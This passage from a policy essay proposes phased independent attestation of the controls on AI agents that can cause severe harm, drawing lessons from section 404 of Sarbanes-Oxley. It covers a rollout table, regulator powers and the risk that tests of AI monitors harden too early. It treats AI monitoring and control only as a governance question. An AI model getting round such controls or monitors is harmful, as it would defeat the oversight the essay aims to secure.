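It could start with agents that can cause severe and irreversible harm, whatever the size of the company:

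| Year | What the company does | What the attester does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists its agents, states what their controls should prevent, and publishes a management assessment | Nothing required |
| 2 | Fixes the weaknesses that the trial tests reveal | Runs trial tests and reports privately to the company and a regulator |
| 3 | Publishes the attester's opinion with its own assessment | Gives a full opinion |

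In the trial year, the regulator could compare how different attesters graded similar failures and correct the standard before anyone relied on a published opinion. But customers and patients would hear nothing about weaknesses that year, so the regulator would need the power to restrict or stop a dangerous agent immediately.

Delays can also become permanent, as they did for the smallest companies under section 404(b). The law could make that less likely by setting the date of each phase in advance, so that a further delay would need a new vote.

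The most serious objection to starting early is that the rules would fix immature tests in place. Companies would build their systems to pass them, attesters would train staff to run them, and both would have reasons to resist better tests. The history of section 404 partly supports this worry. The SEC set the $700 million threshold for its largest category of companies in 2005 and has not updated it since, and accounting firms are now trying to protect their attestation fees.

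The PCAOB replaced its first internal control standard within three years, after learning its flaws from audits conducted under it. Waiting for mature tests could mean waiting indefinitely, because attesters learn little about which tests work until they have to use them.

The objection is also stronger for some controls than for others. Checking whether a payment system blocks a forbidden transfer will still make sense in ten years, but the best way to test an AI monitor could change within months. The law should therefore contain only the lasting duties to state a claim, let an independent attester test it and publish the result. The test methods belong in a separate standard that expires every two years unless the regulator reviews and renews it.
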